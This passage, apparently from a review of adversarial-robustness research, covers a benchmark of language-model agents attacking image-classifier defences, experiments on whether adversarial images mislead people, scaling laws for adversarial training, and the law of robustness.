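But breaking a defence may not require new ideas. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques against the multi-resolution ensemble, and say the work was mainly a matter of applying them rigorously. They hold a defence's designers mainly responsible for trying every plausible attack before claiming robustness. Developers of language models face a similar problem, since users routinely find ways around their safeguards.

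If the techniques for breaking defences are known, software agents might be able to apply them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Unlike many security benchmarks, it uses a task that researchers in the field regularly do themselves, so a model that did well would be immediately useful. It includes simplified defences that resemble homework exercises and defences with real research code.

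One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% and 21%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that real code is much harder to attack than exercise code. The system that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences, so success on exercises does not reliably predict success on real defences.

These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because language models have improved greatly since then. A more capable agent could make it practical to attack every new defence individually instead of relying on a fixed suite of attacks. Its results would still need an independent check that each perturbation stays within the budget, since experienced researchers failed to notice that their own attack exceeded it.

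## 2022 to 2024: larger robust networks and attacks that also mislead people

Fort's lecture audience gave two attacked images the same labels the network did. Controlled experiments on whether attacks mislead people had begun in 2018, and their results depend heavily on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks bias people's choices slightly, while those computed on adversarially trained networks can make most people name a different animal, although these perturbations are easy to see. By 2024, larger-scale adversarial training had produced a CIFAR-10 network so robust that attacks within the standard budget of 8/255 sometimes changed what people saw too, so the benchmark's original labels are no longer a fair test for those images.

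### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, applied a transfer attack to human vision. Because they could not compute gradients through a brain, they computed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, hoping it would also affect people. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurs the image more toward its edges, as the eye does.

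Each of 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32 levels, which Elsayed and colleagues chose to be noticeable but too small to change the label a person with unlimited time would give.

Any visible perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture worse. To control for this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which preserves its size and texture but destroys its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones less than 1.5% of the time.

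Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on those with the flipped perturbation. Attacked photographs also lowered accuracy relative to the flipped control for 16 of 24 people judging spiders and snakes, and for 23 of 32 judging broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They report that error rates were on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked photographs than on the flipped control.

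Another condition removed the correct answer from the choices and used slightly larger perturbations, of 40 levels. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" when the only buttons were "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, participants chose the target class more than half the time. The perturbations therefore carried some information about that class and did not merely hide the original object.

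Elsayed and colleagues did not claim such an effect for people with unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of attacked photographs and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. The researchers accept that perturbations this large may simply have covered the details that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

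Mądry and colleagues had judged by eye that attacks on their robust digit network would mislead people, and Tsipras and colleagues had published attacked photographs that seemed to show another class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this on 119 people recruited online. The photographs were 224×224 pixels and came from nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and insect. Each appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern after it, and the participant then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit.

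The researchers computed the perturbations with PGD on four versions of ResNet50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. To correct for inattention, they included trials with a blue circle or triangle that an attentive person could not get wrong. Participants answered randomly only 4.9% of the time on average, so the correction made little difference.

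At an L2 size of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Random noise and perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. According to the supplement to the paper's conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misidentified 13.4% of photographs with random noise of up to that size and 11.6% of clean ones.

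The 90% figure does not by itself show that people saw a different animal, because someone who could make out nothing and guessed among the nine buttons would be wrong 89% of the time. Attacks aimed at a chosen category give stronger evidence. With perturbations of size 30, people picked the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, left their choices at the baseline level.

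Targeted attacks also worked on photographs from other sources. The success rate was 51% for new pictures of the same nine categories and 55% for arbitrary photographs, including some from the internet. It was 70% when the starting image was pure noise, although for some target classes the resulting pictures were often unconvincing.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm" because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, more than four times the perturbation size of 30. But the perturbations are large for attack research, where Gaziv and colleagues' project web page gives a typical L2 size of 3 or less. On a 224×224 image, a size of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per value, well above the 4 to 8 levels that people often detected in the bird test. Because these label-changing perturbations are visible, the result does not show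 that an invisible change can make a dog look like a bird.

Smaller perturbations had some effect. People chose the target more than 10% of the time once the perturbation passed an L2 size of 9, or about 6 levels per value, while blending in another photograph needed a size of 47 to reach the same rate. Attacks on the network adversarially trained at a budget of 1 misled people less than attacks on the one trained at 3, but raising the training budget to 10 did not mislead them any more.

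In a follow-up at a size of 20, the perturbations misled about the same share of people after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200, so short viewing does not explain the result, though it might explain that of the 2018 experiment. People were still less sensitive than robust networks. They needed perturbations about twice as large to reach the same error rate as a second network trained in the same way as the first. Because the attacks used a network's gradients as a substitute for a person's, smaller perturbations may also mislead people.

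Earlier psychology experiments gave conflicting results on how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. It fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Much of the original agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

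Gaziv and colleagues avoided part of this problem by offering the same nine answers for every photograph and by comparing several sources of perturbation. But their participants could not answer "none of these", so the 60% may include some guesses based on faint hints of the target.

### Small biases with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller perturbations influence people who can look for as long as they like. They used L-infinity sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels on 256×256 photographs. People would nearly always name the object correctly, so the researchers had them compare two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, they might perturb one copy of an omelette photograph toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", then ask which looked more like a cat.

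In other trials, the question would be which copy looked more like a truck. Asking both questions about the same pair rules out a preference for the sharper or less distorted copy, because that preference would not change with the question. At a size of 2 levels, the 389 participants chose the copy that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Over all four sizes, people were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

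The effect is statistically reliable but too small to change a label. When people classified single attacked images, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 levels. The question about omelettes is also odd, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

The largest of these perturbations changed each value by up to 16 levels, not much less than the average of about 20 in Gaziv and colleagues' study. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but perturbation size alone is unlikely to explain why this study found a bias of a few points while Gaziv and colleagues redirected most answers. Their comparison of ordinary and robust networks at equal perturbation sizes points to adversarial training as the main reason.

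In a further test by Veerabadran and colleagues, people tended to judge images perturbed using a vision transformer to be better examples of the target class than images perturbed using a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

### Adversarial training with more computation

Meanwhile, other researchers studied how much robustness they could gain by scaling up adversarial training. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied network size from 36 million to 266 million weights, the number of attack steps from one to ten, and the length of training. Some networks also trained on a million synthetic images.

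They also compared the original form of adversarial training with TRADES, which combines the loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions. A constant sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

Debenedetti and colleagues sorted the networks by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level, and fitted a curve:

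accuracy (%) = 50.86 × (operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take nearly seven tenfold increases in computation. That estimate is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded to two decimal places, and a small change in the exponent would change the estimate a lot. Electricity use, in contrast, rose almost in proportion to computation.

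The curve describes the particular methods that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, not a limit on adversarial training. Their best network reached 60.14%, but the leaderboard already included one above 70%, trained on more and better synthetic images. They also tried to reproduce an earlier network with a published accuracy of 63.58% and got 59.92% with what they believed was the same set-up. Networks trained with synthetic images improved faster as computation increased than networks trained without them, and Debenedetti and colleagues recommended more work on extra data.

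Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, scaled up adversarial training on ImageNet much further. They argued that adversarial training had stayed with small networks and low-resolution images while the rest of machine learning moved beyond them. Their method, AdvXL, trained a very large vision transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. It saved computation by using small images for most of the training. The published results table lists 5.12 billion training samples at a resolution of 84×84, followed by 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336.

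The resulting network had 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 71.0% under L-infinity attacks with AutoAttack, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record of 59.6%. The gains were 14.2 points for L2 attacks and 12.9 for L1.

AdvXL shows that a large increase in scale can still improve robustness, but it changed the network, the training images and the training schedule together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The later *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* used generated images and larger networks to reach 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, only half a point more than AdvXL. During training, the loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted, which had to be corrected before scaling further.

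All of these networks had adversarial training. Whether ordinary networks become harder to fool as they grow is a separate question with weaker evidence.

### A scaling law that includes data quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 was still unsolved after a decade. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using each image about once. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which differed in quality.

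They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's activations on generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. The FIDs of their seven sets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts a network's loss L from its number of weights N, the number of training images D, and image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues define quality as 1/FID. Written in terms of F, the FID itself, the formula is:

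L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

B′ = B(1 + F)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + F)^η

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16 (the paper writes η as ε). The loss is TRADES, which combines performance on clean and attacked images.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The last term, E′, is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse images raise E′. They also lower B′, so adding more images reduces the loss less.

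For the largest network in the study, the largest training set and the best generator, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L

This gives 71%. Doubling the size of the network would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, and doubling the number of images by about 1.2. Most of the loss is the part that neither a larger network nor more images would remove.

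The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. When the images are good, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the previous record.

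Their best network, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, is the 2024 leader in the earlier table of CIFAR-10 results. It has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million synthetic samples, drawn from 300 million different images, with real CIFAR-10 photographs mixed in. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, so most of the robustness at this level depends on the original photographs only through the image generators trained on them.

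### The plateau near 90%

If the network and the training set are infinitely large and the synthetic images are perfect, only E is left, a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best existing generator, the lowest loss the formula allows is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives results about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

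Approaching the plateau takes a great deal of computation. With ten PGD steps per update, adversarial training takes about nine times the computation of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Training their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion times fewer.

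The estimate of 10³⁰ is less certain than the conclusion that scaling this method is impractical, because near a plateau a small change in the target greatly changes the computation required. With perfect images, the formula predicts about 86% at 10²⁵ operations and 89% at 10³⁰, so gaining the last three points takes 100,000 times as many operations.

The height of the plateau is also uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that treats poor images differently, and its loss floor for perfect images was 0.52 instead of 0.48. By the same conversion, accuracy would level off at 87%. Both accuracy estimates come from extending the straight line between loss and accuracy well beyond the networks used to fit it. The formulas also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and better methods could have a lower floor.

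### The images that fooled the network

A floor in a fitted curve might come from the training method, the choice of formula or the test itself. To check the test, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

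The human raters got an average of 63.7% of the attacked images right, and GPT-4 got 44.1%. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and the average drop was 25%. So in many cases the attack changed what people saw as well as the network's output.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, which the researchers call deceptive, most raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, one horse looked like a dog after the attack. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

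Leaving out the invalid images changes the network's score from 7,371/10,000 to 7,371/9,273:

| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate for people assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The resulting 90.46% is close to the 90% plateau, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both results. They conclude that limiting a perturbation's L-infinity size does not guarantee that an image keeps its label, and that a network as good as a person would still score about ten points below 100%.

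### How firm the revised score is

The study had only three raters, and they knew its purpose. They may have been better than other people at recognizing attacked images, or more ready to see a wrong class. People also differ in how they see borderline images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is based on the idea that images near a network's decision boundary look different to different people. A larger group of raters could therefore put many of the images in the other category.

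The validity rule errs in both directions. If four raters guess at random among ten classes, at least two will be right about 5% of the time, so a few unrecognizable images will count as valid. An image that one person recognizes with low confidence counts as invalid if nobody else gets it right. Including GPT-4 makes little sense in a test of what people see, though its answers can help an image qualify as valid and can't disqualify one.

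Low resolution accounts for some of the mistakes. CIFAR-10 images have only 32×32 pixels, and the raters mislabelled at least a tenth of these 2,629 images in their clean versions. The images are probably harder than average, since the network failed on them. An image that people cannot recognize before the attack is a poor test image, but the perturbation did not make it invalid.

The assumption that people would label the other 7,371 images perfectly affects the human estimate more than the network's revised score. If people got 95% of them right, their overall accuracy would be 86.8% instead of 90.46% and would no longer closely match the plateau. If 500 of the 7,371 images were invalid, the network's revised score would fall only from 79.49% to 78.3%.

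People and the network also faced different tests. AutoAttack used the network's weights to find its mistakes, while people saw perturbations designed for the network, which made it a transfer attack for them. An attacker who could compute gradients through human vision would presumably find more damaging perturbations, as Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest. The 90.46% therefore measures how often the label remains recognizable to people, not how robust people are. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote.

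Leaving out all 727 images may also overstate the network's robustness, because AutoAttack's main gradient attacks are not designed to find the smallest perturbation that works. Suppose an attack turns a horse into a dog with a change of 8 levels. A change of 3 levels might already have fooled the network while people could still clearly see a horse, and the revised score would not count that weakness. Running a minimum-norm attack on each of the 727 images and showing people the results would establish how often this happens.

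### Consequences for a fixed-budget benchmark

Despite these objections, some attacks within 8/255 do change the label people give. Scoring the network against the original label then counts an answer as wrong even when people agree with it, such as "dog" for an image originally labelled "horse" that people now see as a dog. If all 727 images are invalid, a network that always gave the same answer as people could not reliably score above about 93% on this set of attacked images.

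Invalid images account for a larger share of errors as networks become more robust. An attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network needs only a tiny, noise-like change, so few of the network's errors come from pictures that have changed class. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, 28% of the remaining errors were on invalid images. The share will probably rise for more robust networks, since attackers must use more of the perturbation budget and change features that people also rely on. If it does, small gains near the top of the leaderboard will become weaker evidence of whether a network sees as people do.

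Adversarial training can also change an image so much that its original label no longer clearly fits. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after a ten-step training attack, though the network would still learn to call it a horse. They suggest removing such images from both training and testing, but did not measure how common the images are.

The revised score cannot simply replace the old one, because the attacked images depend on the network. The same photograph may produce an invalid image in an attack on one network and a recognizable image in an attack on another. A fair comparison would need new human judgements for every network, or an agreed set of photographs to exclude. Either would take more work than running AutoAttack. A smaller perturbation budget would avoid many invalid images but would also make the test easier. A full robustness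 curve would show how much of a network's advantage depends on the largest perturbations.

It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond CIFAR-10. Invalid images are probably less common on ImageNet, where rankings use a budget of 4/255. That budget allows an L2 size of at most 6.1 on a 224×224 image, and in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which people chose the attacker's target did not reach 10% until the size was 9. However, their perturbations had an L2 limit and came from one network design, and attacks on a network as robust as AdvXL might mislead people at smaller sizes.

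Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their attacked images in an online quiz and offered more on request, so that others could improve on their estimate. The closest later checks tested different attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) placed geometric patterns of increasing opacity over photographs and asked six people to choose among ten classes with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity level. The test was small, with 25 photographs per level, but it confirmed that the attack generally left the objects recognizable.

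Researchers still use the original scoring. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255 through RobustBench. The original scores are useful for comparing networks whose scores are far apart, and they keep results comparable across years. However, they poorly measure the gap between networks and humans, which Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggests is several points smaller than the leaderboard scores indicate.

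## 2023 to 2026: whether larger ordinary networks need larger perturbations

The large robust networks of 2023 and 2024 all used adversarial training. Ordinary networks also grew over this period, and *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argued that this growth had itself made successful perturbations larger and easier to see. The researchers found that more accurate ImageNet networks needed larger perturbations. But they did not isolate the effect of network size or test whether people could see the changes, and their attack may not have found the smallest successful perturbations. Later white-box attacks fooled ordinary networks with up to 300 million weights by changing each pixel value by at most three brightness levels.

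### The study of 283 networks

Linsley and colleagues downloaded 265 ordinary networks: 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids of the two. They added four adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 14 networks trained to attend to the same parts of an image as people do. They tested the networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category.

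For each network and photograph, they searched for the smallest L2 budget at which PGD could make the network answer wrongly. They started with a wide range of budgets and attacked at its midpoint, then kept the lower half of the range if the attack succeeded and the upper half if it failed. They repeated this until the range was narrow, using three PGD steps for each attack. A network's "perturbation tolerance" is the average L2 size of the perturbations found this way.

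Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to tolerate larger perturbations. The rank correlation between accuracy and tolerance was 0.70 (1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Transformers had higher tolerance than convolutional networks on average. The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA, classified 89.57% of ImageNet images correctly. EVA's tolerance was close to that of the adversarially trained networks, and it was about 22% more accurate than they were.

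A 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet networks had found the opposite pattern, with the more accurate networks generally less robust. Both studies compared networks that differed in many ways, so either trend could come from the choice of networks.

### Perturbations that miss the object

Linsley and colleagues also measured where the perturbations fell. They used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of each photograph that matter for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the map and the perturbation. A high correlation means the attack mostly changed the regions people rely on.

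This overlap fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an average overlap of 0.38. EVA's was −0.15, so attacks on it tended to change the background more than the object. Convolutional networks had more overlap than transformers.

People may notice a large change to a photograph's background and still label the photograph the same way. The falling overlap therefore suggests that attacks on the more accurate ordinary networks are not starting to change the labels people would give, whereas many large perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks do change them. The overlap measure cannot confirm this, because ClickMe records which parts of the original photographs people find useful, not how they label the attacked ones.

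### Harmonised networks

The 14 additional networks had a training method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × (mismatch with the human maps) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The method calculates the mismatch by measuring how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel and comparing the result with the ClickMe map at several resolutions. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. ClickMe covers nearly 200,000 of the training photographs, and the rest contribute only the ordinary loss.

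A harmonised ResNet-50 had a lower average tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 compared with 23.95), but it was 14% more accurate. Attacks on harmonised networks overlapped more with the human maps than attacks on any other network. In one example, the perturbation distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the photograph almost unchanged.

These results show that the training method can change a network's measured tolerance without making the network larger. But the harmonizer shapes the same gradients that PGD follows. If training concentrates the gradients on a monkey's face, a short gradient attack will mostly change the face, even if a smaller change elsewhere would fool the network. Linsley and colleagues did not report testing the harmonized networks with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack, either of which could show whether such smaller changes exist.

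*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, which Feng, Linsley and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, is a revised version of their 2023 paper. It again found that tolerance rose with accuracy while overlap fell, and reported that adversarial training and harmonisation each improved both measures. The 2023 abstract had described the perturbations as "bigger and more easily detectable". The revised abstract still reports greater tolerance but omits the claim about detectability.

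### Whether three steps find the smallest perturbation

The attack took only three steps, so it may have missed much smaller perturbations. DeepFool, which usually takes fewer than three steps, had found perturbations nearly three times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on an ordinary ImageNet network. The search over budgets does not solve this problem, because it finds the smallest budget at which the three-step attack works, and a longer attack might succeed with a smaller one.

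If the attack overestimated every network's smallest perturbation by the same factor, the correlation with accuracy would not change. But it may overestimate more for some networks than for others, which can reverse their order, as the fast gradient sign method did with GoogLeNet and CaffeNet.

The update formula in the appendix suggests one way this could happen. Each step adds the gradient, multiplied by a fixed step size, to the current perturbation. A very confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient, so the second and third steps would barely change the direction set by the first, and the attack would be little better than a single step. This would not apply if the code rescales the gradient, as many versions of PGD do.

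Linsley and colleagues compared PGD with the slower Carlini–Wagner attack on 50 convolutional networks and 50 transformers, using 100 of the photographs. The two attacks ranked the networks' tolerance similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so the PGD ranking is probably not mostly an artefact of a short attack. However, one attack's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's, and the correlation does not measure how much smaller the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were.

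The paper also does not establish that tolerance to the Carlini–Wagner attack rises with accuracy, because it does not report the correlation between the two. If accuracy correlates at 0.70 with PGD tolerance, and PGD tolerance correlates at 0.71 with Carlini–Wagner tolerance, the missing correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 1. A value near the middle, 0.5, is a reasonable guess.

### How accuracy and resolution raise the average

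The published search procedure can make a more accurate network look more robust when it is not. It counts an attack as successful whenever the network's answer differs from the correct label. If the network misclassifies a photograph before the attack, every trial counts as a success and the search returns a perturbation size near zero. Suppose two networks both need a perturbation of size 10 on every photograph they classify correctly, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. The procedure would report average sizes of about 7 and 9.

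Resolution has a similar effect. The researchers gave each network images of the size it required, which is 336×336 pixels for EVA and 224×224 for many older networks. Changing every pixel value by the same amount produces an L2 size 1.5 times as large on the bigger image.

Differences in image size and accuracy can together raise the average L2 size substantially. For example, one network might take 224×224 images and have 75% accuracy, while another takes 336×336 images and has 90%. If both need the same change per pixel value on the photographs they get right, the second network's average L2 size is 1.5 × 0.90/0.75 = 1.8 times as large. A rank correlation uses only the order of the networks, so it does not show how much of the measured increase these differences explain.

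Linsley and colleagues also attacked the networks under an L-infinity limit, which largely answers the objection about resolution because having more pixels does not by itself increase the largest change to any one of them. Misclassified photographs still affect the results, and PGD could still miss smaller perturbations.

The strength of the L-infinity trend is unclear. The main text presents a correlation of 0.72 as a repeat of the accuracy result, but the appendix describes the same figure as the correlation between a network's L2 and L-infinity tolerances. If the appendix is right, the correlation between accuracy and L-infinity tolerance could be almost anything from 0 to 1. The direction of the trend is less doubtful, because the appendix includes a plot that it describes as showing L-infinity tolerance rising with accuracy.

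### Why the correlation does not isolate scale

Linsley and colleagues attribute the trend to scale, but they correlated tolerance with accuracy, not with the number of weights or training images. The most accurate networks tend to be larger, newer and trained on more images, and many are transformers. Any of these differences could affect tolerance. The higher average tolerance of transformers suggests that design matters, although the transformers may also have had better training.

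To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would need to train networks of one design on the same images at the same resolution and vary only the number of weights. They could then compare the networks on photographs that all of them classify correctly. Varying the training images while holding size fixed would measure the effect of data.

### Whether people could see the perturbations

Readers cannot tell from the reported sizes whether the perturbations are visible, because the units are unclear. The paper gives the search range as 0.001 to 10, but the averages for the two ResNet-50s are 14.69 and 23.95. An average cannot exceed the largest budget searched, so either the range and the averages use different units or one of them is wrong.

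The table converts the two averages into root-mean-square changes per pixel value under three possible scales, assuming 224×224 images. Many ImageNet networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation before processing them, so one unit on the standardised scale is about 0.225 of the brightness range.

| Scale of the reported L2 size | Harmonised ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
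|---|---|---|
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 | 9.7 levels | 15.7 levels |
| Standardised pixel values | 2.2 levels | 3.5 levels |
| Pixel values from 0 to 255 | 0.04 levels | 0.06 levels |

On the first scale, people would probably notice both perturbations. On the last scale, neither would be visible, and the adversarially trained network would be easier to fool than the ordinary network that Carlini and Wagner attacked with an average change of 0.16 levels. That is hard to believe, although the paper says it kept images between 0 and 255, which suggests this scale. The standardised scale gives more plausible sizes, but they are close to the limit of what people can see, which varies with the picture and the viewer.

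Linsley and colleagues suggested that scale may be enough to make attacks detectable, but they did not test this hypothesis or ask people whether they could detect the perturbations. They judged from example images that successful attacks on large, accurate transformers can be visible. The examples cover six transformers with over 86% accuracy, and attacks on these networks may need unusually large changes.

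### AutoAttack on ordinary networks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel used stronger attacks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* and found a much weaker link between performance and robustness. They ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet classifiers, up from 114 in the 2025 preprint. Most were convolutional networks, and a few had adversarial training. They used small L-infinity budgets of a quarter of a level, half a level and one level so that the networks would keep enough accuracy to compare.

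Researchers compared robust accuracy with each network's average score on a set of engineering tests, including accuracy on ImageNet and on distorted pictures. The score explained 19% of the variation in robust accuracy for perturbations of a quarter of a level, 7% for half a level and 2% for one level, though the last result was not statistically significant.

The decline may occur because higher clean accuracy helps less as the budget grows. At a very small budget, robust accuracy is still close to clean accuracy, so networks that do better on normal images also do better under attack. If fooling these networks also took much larger perturbations, their advantage should have persisted at larger budgets.

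The result does not directly contradict the 283-network study, because Hoak and colleagues used fixed budgets instead of searching for the smallest perturbation, and their engineering score covers more than ImageNet accuracy. Neither study measured the effect of the number of weights. But AutoAttack is a more reliable test than three steps of PGD. Hoak and colleagues removed networks that AutoAttack could not evaluate because of gradient masking, including seven from a family with a first layer modelled on the visual cortex. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated this family's robustness.

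The study also tested the idea behind harmonisation, that networks resembling human or animal vision are more robust. At the smallest budget, average similarity to recorded brain activity explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour 6%. At one level, the figures were 3% and zero.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better. Networks that processed texture more like people do were more robust, while those that were good at recognising objects with their overall structure broken up were less robust. But with 105 tests, about five would seem significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The adversarially trained networks may also account for part of the link with texture. Harmonisation encourages networks to be like people in one specific way, by attending to the same regions, so the weak average relationship does not rule out a benefit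 from it.

### The law of robustness

There is a mathematical reason to expect that small networks cannot be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied functions that fit n training examples with d input values each, using p adjustable parameters. They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves a given L2 distance. Under certain conditions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they proved:

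sensitivity ≥ √(nd/p)

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. For a network with 60,000 parameters, the bound on sensitivity is √784 = 28. With 6 million parameters it is 2.8, and it reaches 1 at about 47 million. If the images have length 1 and the two labels are −1 and +1, an output with a sensitivity of 28 can switch from one label to the other over a distance of 2/28, or about 0.07, while at a sensitivity of 1 the switch takes a distance of at least 2.

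The proof first bounds the chance that one fixed function fits random labels. The images must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any slowly changing function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. Such a function rarely gives +1 to many images and −1 to many others. If its sensitivity is L, the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Smoothly adjusting p parameters gives roughly e^p distinct functions to try. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

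The inequality sets a minimum sensitivity but no maximum. A small network that fits its training data closely must be sensitive somewhere, but a large one may be sensitive too. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with about nd parameters that fits the data with low sensitivity by placing a smooth bump around each training image. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, but nothing in it favours such a function. For example, the wide, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested in 2017 had almost no robustness.

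Bubeck and Sellke compared their bound with the adversarially trained, robust MNIST networks from the same study. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels allow, they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, for which the bound requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gave 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They call these estimates highly speculative.

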